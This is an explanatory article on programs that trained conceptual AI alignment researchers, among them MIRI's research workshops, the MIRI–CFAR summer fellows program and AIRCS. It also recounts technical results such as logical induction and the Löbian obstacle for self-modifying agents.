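# Programs that tried to train conceptual and theoretical alignment researchers

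## What conceptual alignment research is and why programs were set up to teach it

AI alignment is the problem of building advanced AI systems that reliably do what people want, even when the systems are more capable than the people in charge. Nobody has yet stated the problem exactly. Words like "goal", "agent" and "what people want" are clear enough for conversation but too imprecise to base a theory on.

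Conceptual alignment research is the study of what the alignment problem is and what could solve it, mainly through argument, definition and mathematics. Since 2012 several organizations have tried to teach it through workshops, residential programs, an incubator, fellowships and courses. One of the earliest was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

Conceptual alignment research differs from empirical work on existing models. An empirical researcher might change a language model's training and then count how often the model misleads its users, which gives evidence of whether the change had an effect. A conceptual researcher might propose a definition of "misleading" for a machine. No similar measurement can test that definition, so other people have to think about whether it captures what matters. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research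 + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) divides the whole field in two along similar lines.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research from other kinds by how people check the work. They can't rely mainly on experiments or proofs, which leaves "just thinking about it", and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching agreement that way fairly weak. He groups mathematics with physics and biology instead, because the methods for checking a proof are strong. The programs taught a good deal of mathematics, though, so their participants did both kinds of work. Anyone with the training can check a theorem, but a proof can't establish whether the definitions in it have anything to do with real AI systems.

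### Four kinds of product

In 2022, Nora Ammann, one of the organizers of the PIBBSS fellowship, which brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, sorted the possible products of conceptual research into four kinds.

The first is a clearer concept. MIRI calls this work deconfusion, and Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained it using infinity. A ten-year-old who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity" is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians developed better concepts, which students can now learn without being as clever as the people who found them. In alignment, the concept of an "agent" needs the same clarification. A chess program is separate from the board it reasons about, but a robot is part of the world it reasons about, so it also has to reason about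 itself.

A conceptual researcher can also specify a risk scenario, which is a definite account of how things go wrong. For example, training might produce an AI system with internal goals that only partly overlap with what its trainers were selecting for. Evolution similarly selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans want ice cream and use birth control.

Ammann's third product is a description of target behavior, meaning what a safe system would do. Truthfulness is one example, and it is attractive because researchers might be able to define it without first working out a full theory of human values.

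A formalized proposal, which is a plan for building a safe system, comes last. In iterated amplification, for example, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI model, and a new model learns to reproduce those answers. The person then repeats the process with the improved model.

The four kinds of work inform one another. A clearer concept of agency can reveal a gap in a risk scenario, and a good risk scenario can show that a proposal would fail. Ammann also noticed a morale problem. Because everyone ultimately wants full proposals, someone who spends months on a definition may feel they aren't doing the real work.

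### From a vague question to an algorithm

In a public question-and-answer session, MIRI (2016) described its ideal researcher as someone who can take difficult philosophical problems and "break off parts of them to formalize mathematically". It gave the example of logical uncertainty, which is useful to follow because one of the people involved later wrote about the mistaken approaches.

The starting question was how to be uncertain about mathematics. You can know exactly how a program works and still not know what it will output, because you haven't had time to run it. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) describes an agent choosing between two methods of sorting data. Running both would show which is faster but defeat the purpose of choosing, so the agent needs to make a sensible guess.

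The first difficulty was that ordinary probability theory does not allow such a guess. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a reasoner who follows the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives this example and traces recognition of the problem back to at least 1950. MIRI's *New report* (January 2015) said there was still no satisfactory theory.

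The second difficulty was that nobody knew what a solution would look like. Researchers usually listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have, then tried to find out which were possible. Two properties turned out to matter most. A good reasoner should respect logical relationships even before it has finished checking them. For example, its probabilities for "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone runs the program. It should also learn from frequencies, and assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that some far-off digit of pi is a 7.

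In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant dates the first thoughts on the subject to June 2013. Garrabrant worked on an early proposal with Abram Demski, who had independently found a better version. It lasted about a year, until the two saw that certain observations could drastically lower a probability in a way they couldn't accept. Garrabrant then set a challenge called the Benford test. By a known statistical law, the first digit of a number far too large to compute should be a 1 about 30% of the time, and a good algorithm should learn to assign that probability. The group failed to pass the test for roughly six months. In March 2015 Garrabrant passed it with a self-described "really hacky and ugly" algorithm.

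That left two algorithms, one good at frequencies and the other at logical consistency in the long run. The third difficulty was combining them, because the methods behind one didn't help with the other. Garrabrant's first noticeable step, at the first MIRI summer fellows program in July 2015, was only a new intermediate goal, a stricter version of consistency that no algorithm yet met.

The answer, which came on a walk to work in February 2016, was to treat each probability as a price. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell. If "odd" trades at 70 cents and "even" at 60, a trader who sells one share of each takes in $1.30 and will owe at most $1. Similarly, if shares in "this digit of pi is a 7" trade at 30 cents, digit after digit, a trader who sells ten of them takes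 in $3 and will owe about $1. A trader could earn unlimited profits if the market never corrected these mistakes. A single requirement therefore covers both properties: no trading strategy that a computer can generate reasonably quickly (in polynomial time), and that risks only a finite amount, should be able to earn unlimited profits.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this the logical induction criterion, and their algorithm meets it by construction. For any trader whose orders vary continuously with prices, there are prices at which that trader makes no trades. The algorithm merges many traders into one, adds more every day, and sets each day's prices so that the merged trader makes no trades.

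The same paper lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, some of which no computable method can satisfy together. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and then proved that ten more follow. This is hard to see as a coincidence, and it is about the best evidence this kind of work can offer that a definition is on the right track. But it doesn't show that the algorithm is useful. The algorithm is extremely inefficient, and its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Soares later described logical inductors as an interesting hint about how probabilistic reasoning in mathematics works, but not a full answer.

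### Why the skill is hard to teach

Two years and eight months passed between Garrabrant's first thoughts and the walk to work. For much of that time, his only feedback was that another idea had failed, and he was working on a problem where a proof could show the failure. Someone working on an informal risk scenario or a definition of target behavior doesn't get even that feedback. A three-month fellowship usually ends before anyone can tell whether a participant's idea was good.

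Published papers don't fill the gap well. In April 2016 MIRI announced the two partial results and presented combining them as an open problem. By Garrabrant's account, the core of the solution was already two months old, and MIRI was still undecided about making it public. A newcomer learning the field from its papers that spring would have had an outdated picture of it.

Experts also disagree about what counts as progress. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, reviewed five MIRI results in unusual depth, with help from four technical advisers and eight outside academics. Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty. The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for one paper on automated proof. The advisers compared the total to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Logical induction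 was one of the five results, but it was still unpublished. MIRI presented it in person, and no outside academic reviewed it.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that neither of the two precursor papers was compelling alone, and wrote that MIRI was interested because the obvious methods for the two properties didn't fit together. In the same document, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, argued that the techniques that eventually matter will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hasn't struggled with the problem will assume anyone could have thought of them. This argument has some merit, but it is an uncomfortable defense, because MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, students can't learn much from outside review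 about whether the work is succeeding.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, up from $500,000 in 2016. One major reason for the increase was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy's own advisers remained skeptical on balance. If experts can't agree on whether a finished result is valuable, a teacher will find it even harder to judge a beginner's half-finished one.

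Soares attributed part of the disagreement to intuition. He said that choosing which unresolved question to pursue is a matter of mathematical taste, and that explaining the reasons behind that taste had proved "really difficult". This is most of the difficulty in teaching the work. A lecturer can explain the logical induction criterion in an afternoon, but not how to keep choosing sensible next steps through a year of failed proposals. Learners probably have to pick that up by working with someone who can already do it.

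There are few such people. PIBBSS had 14 mentors for 20 fellows in its first summer, and its organizers later considered running parts of the program without mentors, mainly because "mentorship is scarce in the field". Newcomers who work alone often know nobody to ask. Even Garrabrant depended on luck. He knew Demski from a local meetup, and Demski happened to be almost the only other person attempting the same thing.

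### The programs

The organizers responded to these difficulties in different ways. MIRI held workshops where newcomers met its researchers. It was still doing so in November 2016, when its newsletter mentioned a second workshop on machine learning, and by then it was also looking to try out potential hires (MIRI, 2016). It also ran longer residential programs with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. The MATS fellowship assigns participants to established researchers, some of whom lead theory streams, which are groups that do conceptual or mathematical work. Ruby and Bagiński's *Refine* describes the program of that name as "a conceptual research incubator hosted by Conjecture", an alignment company. The program aimed for more varied research agendas than such mentoring tends to produce. In 2026, AFFINE argued for slower thinking.

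| Program | Years, length and cohort size | Teaching method |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI research workshops | From 2012; a series of short workshops | Joint work on open problems with MIRI researchers |
| MIRI and CFAR residential programs | Summer fellows program from 2015 | Reasoning techniques combined with alignment theory |
| MATS theory streams | Running by 2022; one group per mentor | A research project under one mentor |
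| Refine | August to October 2022; three months; 5 participants | Two weeks of reading and debate, then ten weeks of proposing ideas, getting criticism and writing |
| PIBBSS fellowship | From 2022; 12 weeks; 20 fellows in the first year | A six-week reading group, then a project with an alignment mentor, plus two retreats |
| AFFINE | 2026 | Peer teaching |
| Iliad | 2026 | Mathematics courses |

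## MIRI's research workshops: learning by working on open problems

In November 2012, three researchers from outside MIRI spent a week in Berkeley with Eliezer Yudkowsky, working on a problem in mathematical logic. The week produced a new theorem, and MIRI decided to hold more workshops like it. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 of them, the last in July 2018.

Until early 2013, MIRI had mostly done outreach. It then turned to what it called Friendly AI research, roughly what people now call alignment research. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the workshops were meant to find people to hire, introduce more researchers to the open problems, and make progress on those problems. Teaching was a means to all three, but MIRI did not design the workshops as a course.

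### How a workshop ran

Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems the group would work on. Seven people that year attended only the first day. The others worked on the problems for the rest of the workshop, alongside the people who had posed them. Because nobody knew the answers, newcomers could watch experienced researchers drop one idea and choose another, which is the part of the skill that published papers leave out.

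Writing up results was the last step, and it was slow. Benja Fallenstein, a participant from Bristol University, wrote in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) that earlier results had taken "quite a while" to appear even as drafts. In December 2013 the group therefore tried writing during the workshop and in the days just after, while the ideas still felt fresh, and accepted that the write-ups would be quick and somewhat dirty. This produced seven short reports.

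### The Löbian obstacle

The problem that came up most often in these early workshops concerns an AI system that builds other AI systems. Suppose it has a goal and a simple safety rule: it acts only after proving that the action serves the goal. One possible action is to build a smarter successor, or to rewrite its own code, which amounts to the same thing. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, because then it would hardly need a successor. But it can check that the successor follows the same rule, and it would like to reason like this:

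1. The successor acts only when it has proved that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will serve the goal.

Step 2 fails if the successor uses the same axioms and rules of proof, because the first system would then have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can already prove X. (In symbols, if the system proves □X → X, it proves X, where □X means "X is provable".) A system that could prove step 2 for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

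A special case, where X is "1 + 1 = 3", makes this less mysterious. Since X is false, "if the system can prove X, then X is true" means "the system can't prove X". A system that proves even one such falsehood can prove anything, so the sentence amounts to "the system is consistent". Kurt Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

A system can often prove that a weaker system is trustworthy, so it could avoid the problem by building a successor with weaker axioms. But that successor would have to build a still weaker one, and so on, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to achieve.

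Yudkowsky had worked on this with Marcello Herreshoff, a Google engineer, since 2009. They named it the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent "tiles" when it approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They showed technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzles only partially solved. They credited the first workshop with substantially refining the work and the second with refining it further.

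The importance of this work is open to question, since people predict their own behavior tolerably well without proving theorems about it, and engineers prove useful facts about programs every day by writing programs that are easy to check. The usual reply is that ordinary judgment isn't reliable enough for a system that might rewrite itself billions of times, because any mistake would carry over to every later version. That is a good reply for an AI that works by proof, but today's AI systems don't work that way. The obstacle is relevant to them only indirectly, as a simple case in which trusting a copy of yourself is hard.

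### Six workshops in fourteen months

In November 2012, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff spent a week working with Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and Mihály Bárász of Google. They tried replacing proof with probability. Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". The group found a way around this. Suppose a system assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 50%". If the system gave G 40%, it could deduce that G was true and should be certain of it. If it gave G 60%, it could deduce that G was false. The only stable answer is exactly 50%, which works as long as the system knows its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly, because it then can't tell whether G's probability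 is slightly below 50%.

The proof shows that such a system exists but gives no way to compute it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that presented the result, cautioned that the Löbian obstacle remained. Overcoming it with this approach would require a computable version of the system and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using that version.

Twelve people took part in MIRI's three-week workshop in April 2013. MIRI planned for eight newcomers to join the original four for nine days, after which the four would carry on alone, but five people ended up staying throughout. MIRI wanted to try as many problems with as many people as possible, to find out quickly which problems were tractable and which people were promising. The group improved on the November result and on Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle. It also extended earlier work on cooperation between programs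 by Patrick LaVictoire of the University of Wisconsin.

LaVictoire's problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Here the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They do cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. So the programs can prove "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, which is also what stops an agent from trusting its successor, it follows that they can prove that both cooperate.

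Eight people attended MIRI's week-long workshop in July 2013, which MIRI judged to have made less progress per day than the April workshop. The main result was a negative one about reasoners that learn mathematical laws from examples. Some laws have the form "every number has this property", which can be checked one number at a time. Others are more complicated, such as "for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes". The group proved that a reasoner designed to become certain of every true law of the simple kind can end up giving a probability of zero to true laws of the complicated kind.

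In September 2013, 11 people spent a week at a MIRI workshop on decision theory, the study of what it means to choose rationally. They tried to state well-posed problems, invented some new toy problems and made some progress on formalizing one theory.

In November 2013, the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a one-week workshop for 11 people at Oxford, the first one outside Berkeley. The group returned to self-trust and uncertainty about mathematics, and the next workshop built on its progress.

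Thirteen people attended the one-week workshop in December 2013. One of the seven reports, by Jeremy Hahn of Harvard, dealt with a flaw in Abram Demski's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which was the best method at the time. If you learn that exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100 have some property, you should be about 90% sure that an arbitrary number in that range has it, but Demski's method gave roughly 50%. Garrabrant later turned this same difficulty with frequencies into the Benford test.

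Other reports took up the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of sound theories, each able to prove the next one consistent, so an agent's successors can use weaker and weaker theories indefinitely. Yudkowsky's "The Procrastination Paradox" describes the danger of an agent trusting its future versions too much. The agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. Every day it proves that tomorrow's version will press the button, so it never does.

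The week-long workshop produced seven reports, but MIRI acknowledged that several of the results built on the July and November workshops and on research that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done in between. Fallenstein alone wrote three of the reports. Still, two of the six first-time attendees, Hahn and Nate Soares, wrote one each.

### How one newcomer prepared

Soares wrote the most detailed account by a participant, *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014). In August 2013 Soares was a software engineer at Google with degrees in computer science and economics and only two university mathematics courses outside computer science. Over the next eighteen weeks Soares studied for slightly under 500 hours outside work, read seven textbooks (finishing five) and summarized two MIRI papers. Soares did the exercises and restated the hard parts in writing.

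MIRI invited Soares to the December workshop for two days, with the option to stay longer if things went well. Soares spent the weeks before worrying about knowing too little to be useful, then stayed on and helped Fallenstein discover a result about tiling agents that they named Fallenstein's Monster. MIRI made Soares an unpaid research associate within weeks, a full-time researcher in April 2014 and executive director in June 2015.

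This is the workshops' best success story, but most of the learning happened before the workshop. MIRI's list of recommended courses helped, and so did the deadline of having to work with researchers. The workshop itself served more to show MIRI what Soares could do than to teach him. Soares cautioned that the story was a single data point, and few people with a full-time job can keep studying logic for 30 to 40 hours a week.

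Another first-time participant, the mathematical physicist John Baez of UC Riverside, wrote two public posts about the December workshop. Fallenstein recommended one as an introduction to the reports. The post was useful because MIRI had trouble explaining its work to mathematicians.

### What MIRI concluded about 2013

In 2013, 35 different researchers filled the 55 places across the five workshops. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics. Only three held a faculty position of assistant professor or above, and three were women.

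From June to December, MIRI received 227 serious applications through an open call, and it had not finished processing 47 of them by the time of the review. It considered 60 applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop during the year. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI.

When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were to have come, their median answer was 8.5 out of 10. MIRI didn't test what they had learned. The score measures enjoyment, and participants may have answered generously because their hosts were asking.

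Muehlhauser checked the results against the three goals. MIRI, which had ended 2013 with one full-time researcher, expected to hire two participants in the first half of 2014, and in March Muehlhauser announced that it had hired Fallenstein and Soares. He felt that MIRI had produced about as much public research in 2013 as in all the years from 2000 to 2012. He added that this wasn't very surprising, because MIRI had never focused on public research before, and that Yudkowsky's unpublished work from the earlier period far outweighed everything from 2013.

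The remaining goal was the hardest to meet. The workshops introduced many people to the problems but led to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. The mathematician Nik Weaver did write a paper in response to *Tiling Agents*, and he came to the December workshop for a day to give a tutorial on it. But an earlier, more casual meeting had arguably done better. In March 2010 MIRI held a decision theory workshop that led to a mailing list, and by 2013 much of the recent progress on MIRI's style of decision theory had come from the list, mostly from people who didn't work at MIRI. A mailing list lets people keep talking after a workshop ends.

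One of several lessons Muehlhauser drew was that MIRI needed more experienced participants. Those who came were very bright but almost all under 30, with few publications. Older researchers would know more of the related results, have better research tactics and be more practiced at writing for peer review.

Communication was another weakness. When he approached the top researchers MIRI wanted to work with, they most often complained that the work wasn't formal enough, or that following it took more effort than they wanted to make. His example was a conversation with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, one of the newcomers at the April workshop. Clear explanations were also slow to write. *Tiling Agents* had taken about two months of researchers' time, and MIRI began experimenting with having Yudkowsky write rough notes for other people to turn into readable posts.

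According to Muehlhauser, the people who contributed most to Yudkowsky's open problems were those who thought about them in terms of AI. Others could work all day on something very close to the real question and produce nothing that helped answer it. He thought many of the problems could still pass as ordinary problems in logic, economics or computer science, and he had found earlier academic work related to every one. A mathematician could enjoy the Löbian obstacle, for example, without caring about AI. If Muehlhauser was right about who contributed most, even a clever person with a well-stated problem needs to understand what the answer is for, and that takes longer to teach than a day or two of tutorials allows.

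### Shorter workshops, 2014 to 2018

MIRI held only one workshop in 2014, and invited only people who had attended before. Muehlhauser described this as an experiment in which the group could start from the latest research because there were no newcomers to bring up to speed. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), most of that year's research effort went into attracting newcomers and making the material easier to learn, through a research guide, an overview of the open problems, and local workshops called MIRIx. About 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop. The local groups had to cover basics as well as research. *MIRIxUW workshop report*, on a small meeting in 2015, includes both conjectures about assigning probabilities to logical statements and a suggestion that the group help people learn logic.

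From then on, MIRI mostly ran separate events for newcomers and veterans, and made both much shorter.

| Date | Workshops | Length | People at each | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 1 on logic and probability | 9 days | 9 | Veterans only |
| May to August 2015 | 6 introductory | 3 days | 9 to 11 | Newcomers |
| April 2016 | 1 on self-reference in theorem provers | 3 days | 8 | Specialists |
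| May to June 2016 | 4 within a colloquium series | 1 or 2 days | 14 to 20 | Established AI researchers |
| August and November 2016 | 2 on logic and probability | 3 days | 9 and 13 | Mostly veterans |
| August 2016 to April 2017 | 4 on machine learning and safety | 2 or 3 days | 8 to 17 | People with machine-learning backgrounds |
| March 2017 | 1 on agent foundations | 2 days | 11 | Newcomers |
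| November 2017 | 1 comparing MIRI's approach with Christiano's | 2 days | 10 | Researchers in both |
| July 2018 | 1 on conceptual foundations | 3 days | 13 | Mainly interns |

The six workshops of 2015 came closest to a teaching program. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) says they were meant to ease a "talent bottleneck", as was a longer fellows program that summer. Three workshops covered decision theory, two covered uncertainty about mathematics, and one covered the problem of trusting an agent smarter than yourself. The same four MIRI researchers (Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Yudkowsky) attended all six, with five to seven visitors each time, a ratio few courses match. But each workshop lasted three days, which is only enough time to discuss the problems and start a project, and the results MIRI lists are blog posts rather than papers.

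MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) reports more progress than expected on uncertainty about mathematics, one of the workshop topics. This progress is hard to credit to the workshops, because Scott Garrabrant, who attended the first one in May, had already been thinking about the subject for almost two years.

The 2016 colloquium series, which MIRI hosted with the Future of Humanity Institute, was aimed at the experienced researchers whom Muehlhauser had missed in 2013. Over 22 days, more than 50 people from 25 institutions came for 17 talks and four workshops, with about 15 present on a typical day. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the opening talk. The workshop on preference specification (how to get a system to do what you mean, not what you literally said) was the most active, and some participants began building test environments for AI safety. The series helped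 established researchers meet one another, but it wasn't a way to train new ones. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* reports positive feedback, though attendees wanted more structure. MIRI concluded that future events should be shorter and more focused, like its earlier workshops.

The workshops did well at finding staff over the whole period. MIRI's list shows nine people who first attended with other affiliations and were later listed as MIRI researchers: Fallenstein, Soares, LaVictoire, Garrabrant, Demski, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. This doesn't show that the workshops taught them to do the work, because MIRI picked participants for their ability, several came back many times, and some also attended the fellows program.

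Thirteen people, most of them interns, attended the last event on the list, in July 2018. Seven were from MIRI, five were from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and one had no affiliation. That November, Nate Soares wrote about MIRI's new research directions and its decision to share less of its research by default.

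## The MIRI and CFAR residential programs: reasoning techniques combined with alignment theory

In July 2015, MIRI paid CFAR to run a free three-week program, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, to teach people for longer than a workshop allowed. The two organizations repeated it every summer through 2019. In 2018 they added a series of shorter workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). Both programs taught alignment theory alongside general reasoning techniques, and MIRI hired people from both.

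### Why teach reasoning

CFAR's teaching grew out of the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), Anna Salamon, who often led CFAR, traces the essays to the alignment problem. In her account, Yudkowsky asked how a computer could form an accurate picture of the world, then asked the same about himself. He wanted to know why he believed what he did and whether he would have believed it even if it were false.

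Salamon noticed that when people first heard about the long-term future of AI, even good scientists often had only a stray intuition, such as that AI systems wouldn't harm us because they are our offspring, and then went back to thinking about other things. People can manage most of life by copying those around them, but that doesn't work for a problem those around them have never considered. CFAR therefore had people practice forming and examining their own opinions on everyday problems, where they would get feedback, and hoped they would then apply the same habits to AI.

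Leah, who taught at CFAR for a year, used to describe the job as teaching "defensive driving for your brain". Leah hoped participants would become more comfortable reasoning under uncertainty and more willing to try something that took little time or money and had a one in ten chance of working. The second habit would be useful in conceptual research, where most ideas fail.

### Some of the techniques

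One technique uses what CFAR calls the inner simulator, the part of the mind that produces expectations. On this view, your real beliefs are what you expect to see happen, which may differ from what you say you believe. If you plan to finish an essay by Friday, you can imagine that it's Friday night and the essay isn't done. If that doesn't surprise you, you never really believed in the plan, and you can ask yourself what went wrong in the imagined scene. The same exercise works for AI. Someone may claim to have no opinion on whether a company would switch off a profitable but dangerous AI system, and then find that a headline reporting one outcome would surprise them much more than a headline reporting the other. Salamon argues that people have beliefs even on subjects where they have no credentials, and that they can learn something by questioning those beliefs.

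Double crux is a method for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that would change your conclusion if it turned out to be wrong, and a double crux is a crux for both people. Suppose Ana thinks that companies can fix alignment problems as they appear, and Ben thinks they can't. Ana realizes she would change her mind if a dangerous AI system could pass every safety test before its release, and Ben realizes he would change his if no such system could. They can now discuss whether tests would catch a dangerous system, a narrower question that is easier to find evidence on. A person can also look for cruxes alone, using thought experiments to find out what a vague feeling about AI depends on.

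Other techniques help people decide what to do. In goal factoring, you list what you want from an activity and look for better ways to get it. Salamon gives the example of a doctoral student who could save four months by finishing early, and so should be willing to spend several hours working out how to get an adviser's permission. With Hamming questions, you ask which problems matter most, so that you don't give all your attention to whichever one is in front of you.

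These techniques are sensible, but it isn't obvious that they carry over to research. When the essay deadline arrives on Friday, you find out whether your expectation was right. Research like Scott Garrabrant's on logical uncertainty rarely gives such a clear answer. Someone could become very good at predicting whether they will meet their own deadlines and still have no idea how to define an agent. As recently as 2025, CFAR acknowledged that it had not tested most of its material in randomized trials.

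### The first Summer Fellows Program and its hires

The 2015 program was a last-minute idea. CFAR looked for mathematical ability but set no formal requirements, and planned for people with different backgrounds to teach one another. In its review of that year, CFAR wrote that it had wanted to show it could improve people's thinking enough for them to do important work that few others could. The summer program seemed a good test of this. It required a lot of new teaching material, and the staff felt afterward that they had missed many opportunities.

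CFAR had also created a way to measure, before and after its training, how useful participants were likely to be. CFAR soon dropped the measure as too unwieldy and too awkward to use on people regularly. The program was therefore judged mainly by people's opinions of it and by whom MIRI hired.

Soares called the program a "resounding success". One participant objected that it wasn't clear anyone had gained new skills. The participant thought that people had learned new ideas, used skills they already had, changed their minds about some things and made friends, which was more than enough to explain the hires. Soares replied that he had never claimed to have improved even the typical participant. He had expected a few people to move slightly closer to alignment research. He considered it a resounding success to have caused one very talented person to become a researcher, and would have been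 astonished if the program had converted half the group.

MIRI hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 group. In its review of the year, MIRI said the fellows program and that summer's workshops had led to job offers for two "extremely promising" people, Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász. Neither was new to the work, since Bárász had attended MIRI's first research workshop and Garrabrant was already studying logical uncertainty.

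Soares maintained that at least one of the hires would not have happened without the program, and he may well have been right. Three weeks together gave MIRI a good opportunity to decide whether to offer someone a job and to persuade them to take it. But this fits the participant's explanation as well as Soares's. The hires are good evidence that the program helped MIRI recruit, but weak evidence that it taught anyone to do research.

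### From four phases in 2016 to a writing day in 2019

The 2016 program lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, including startup founders, undergraduates and assistant professors. MIRI said the program's main purpose was to develop new problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions, and to give participants a crash course in MIRI's current research.

The program began with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a day of rest. Participants then took a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda and spent three days working together on research topics, much as they would at a MIRI workshop. After another day off, they spent three days on a mix of activities. They practiced forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which involves giving probabilities to future events and checking them later. They also met MIRI researchers one to one, planned future research and discussed "security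 mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail.

The reasoning retreat was twice as long as the alignment course, which shows that the organizers took their premise seriously. It also left only three days for joint research, no more than MIRI's introductory workshops had offered the summer before.

CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) lists four skills the organizers hoped to teach. One is "doing rationality inside a human brain", which means understanding how people think so that they can allow for their own biases. Another is epistemic rationality, especially deconfusion. Participants were to practice noticing "where the dots don't actually connect" and asking why anyone thinks they know what they claim to know about the future of AI.

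The next skill is knowledge of the field. Participants should know what the leading researchers disagree about, and why a question can look urgent under one set of assumptions and unimportant under another. They should also be able to follow the reasoning behind a proposed solution and judge it for themselves. The last is "generative research skill", the ability to find a good question, follow promising leads and make progress while watching and improving your own thinking. It includes working well with others and explaining the results to them.

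A teacher can explain the disagreements in a field and check whether students understand them, but generative research skill is much harder to teach. CFAR defined this skill as "anything and everything involved in being the sort of thinker" who can do such research, a definition that describes a good researcher but not how to train one.

The program tried to develop taste in research problems mainly through practice. In August 2019, 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers spent 14 days at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California. CFAR (2019) reported that participants attempted research directly, practiced double crux, and heard Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch discuss their research agendas. They also practiced letting their own tastes and confusions decide what they worked on, at least some of the time. This was sensible, because if researchers can't explain their taste in problems,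 students may have to develop their own by choosing problems.

The program also held writing days, when everyone spent the whole day writing posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 posts from the first, held in July 2018. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists 32 posts from the following year, a few of them by staff.

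Many of the 2019 posts attempt the kind of work the program was about. Several, such as "Deconfuse Yourself about Agency" and "Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment", try to clarify the concept of an agent. Others discuss decision theory or how quickly AI might advance. MIRI's *September 2019 newsletter* (2019) called the program "very successful" and highlighted posts by Adele Lopez, Daniel Kokotajlo, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth.

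The results were uneven. Half of the 32 posts have scores of 21 or less from readers' votes, while the top two, both by Kokotajlo, have 165 and 122. Wentworth wrote four of the posts. Votes are a crude measure of quality. The instructions were also to write about ideas participants had already been thinking about, so some of the best ideas may predate the program. Still, the writing day made it much easier to see what participants could do, because almost everyone left with something that other researchers could read and criticize.

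### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

AIRCS began in February 2018. Its workshops were shorter and more frequent than the summer program. Each lasted four or five days and had about 15 participants, few enough for plenty of one-to-one conversation. CFAR and MIRI (2019) described the summer program as leaning more toward mathematics and better suited to people interested in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. AIRCS leaned toward computer science.

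According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the organizers invited people from communities whose style of thinking seemed well suited to the problem, such as functional programmers, who build programs out of mathematical functions. The workshops were free, and MIRI paid for travel from anywhere in the world. A typical day included talks, classes and walks, with games or a night hike in the evening. Some participants were writing doctoral theses on AI safety, while others knew almost nothing about it.

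About half the material was on reasoning and half on alignment. The alignment half covered forecasting, different views of where the technical problems lie, and possible research directions, including Christiano's iterated amplification and MIRI's own ideas. In one session, a speaker explained why an attempt to simulate a worm's nervous system had failed.

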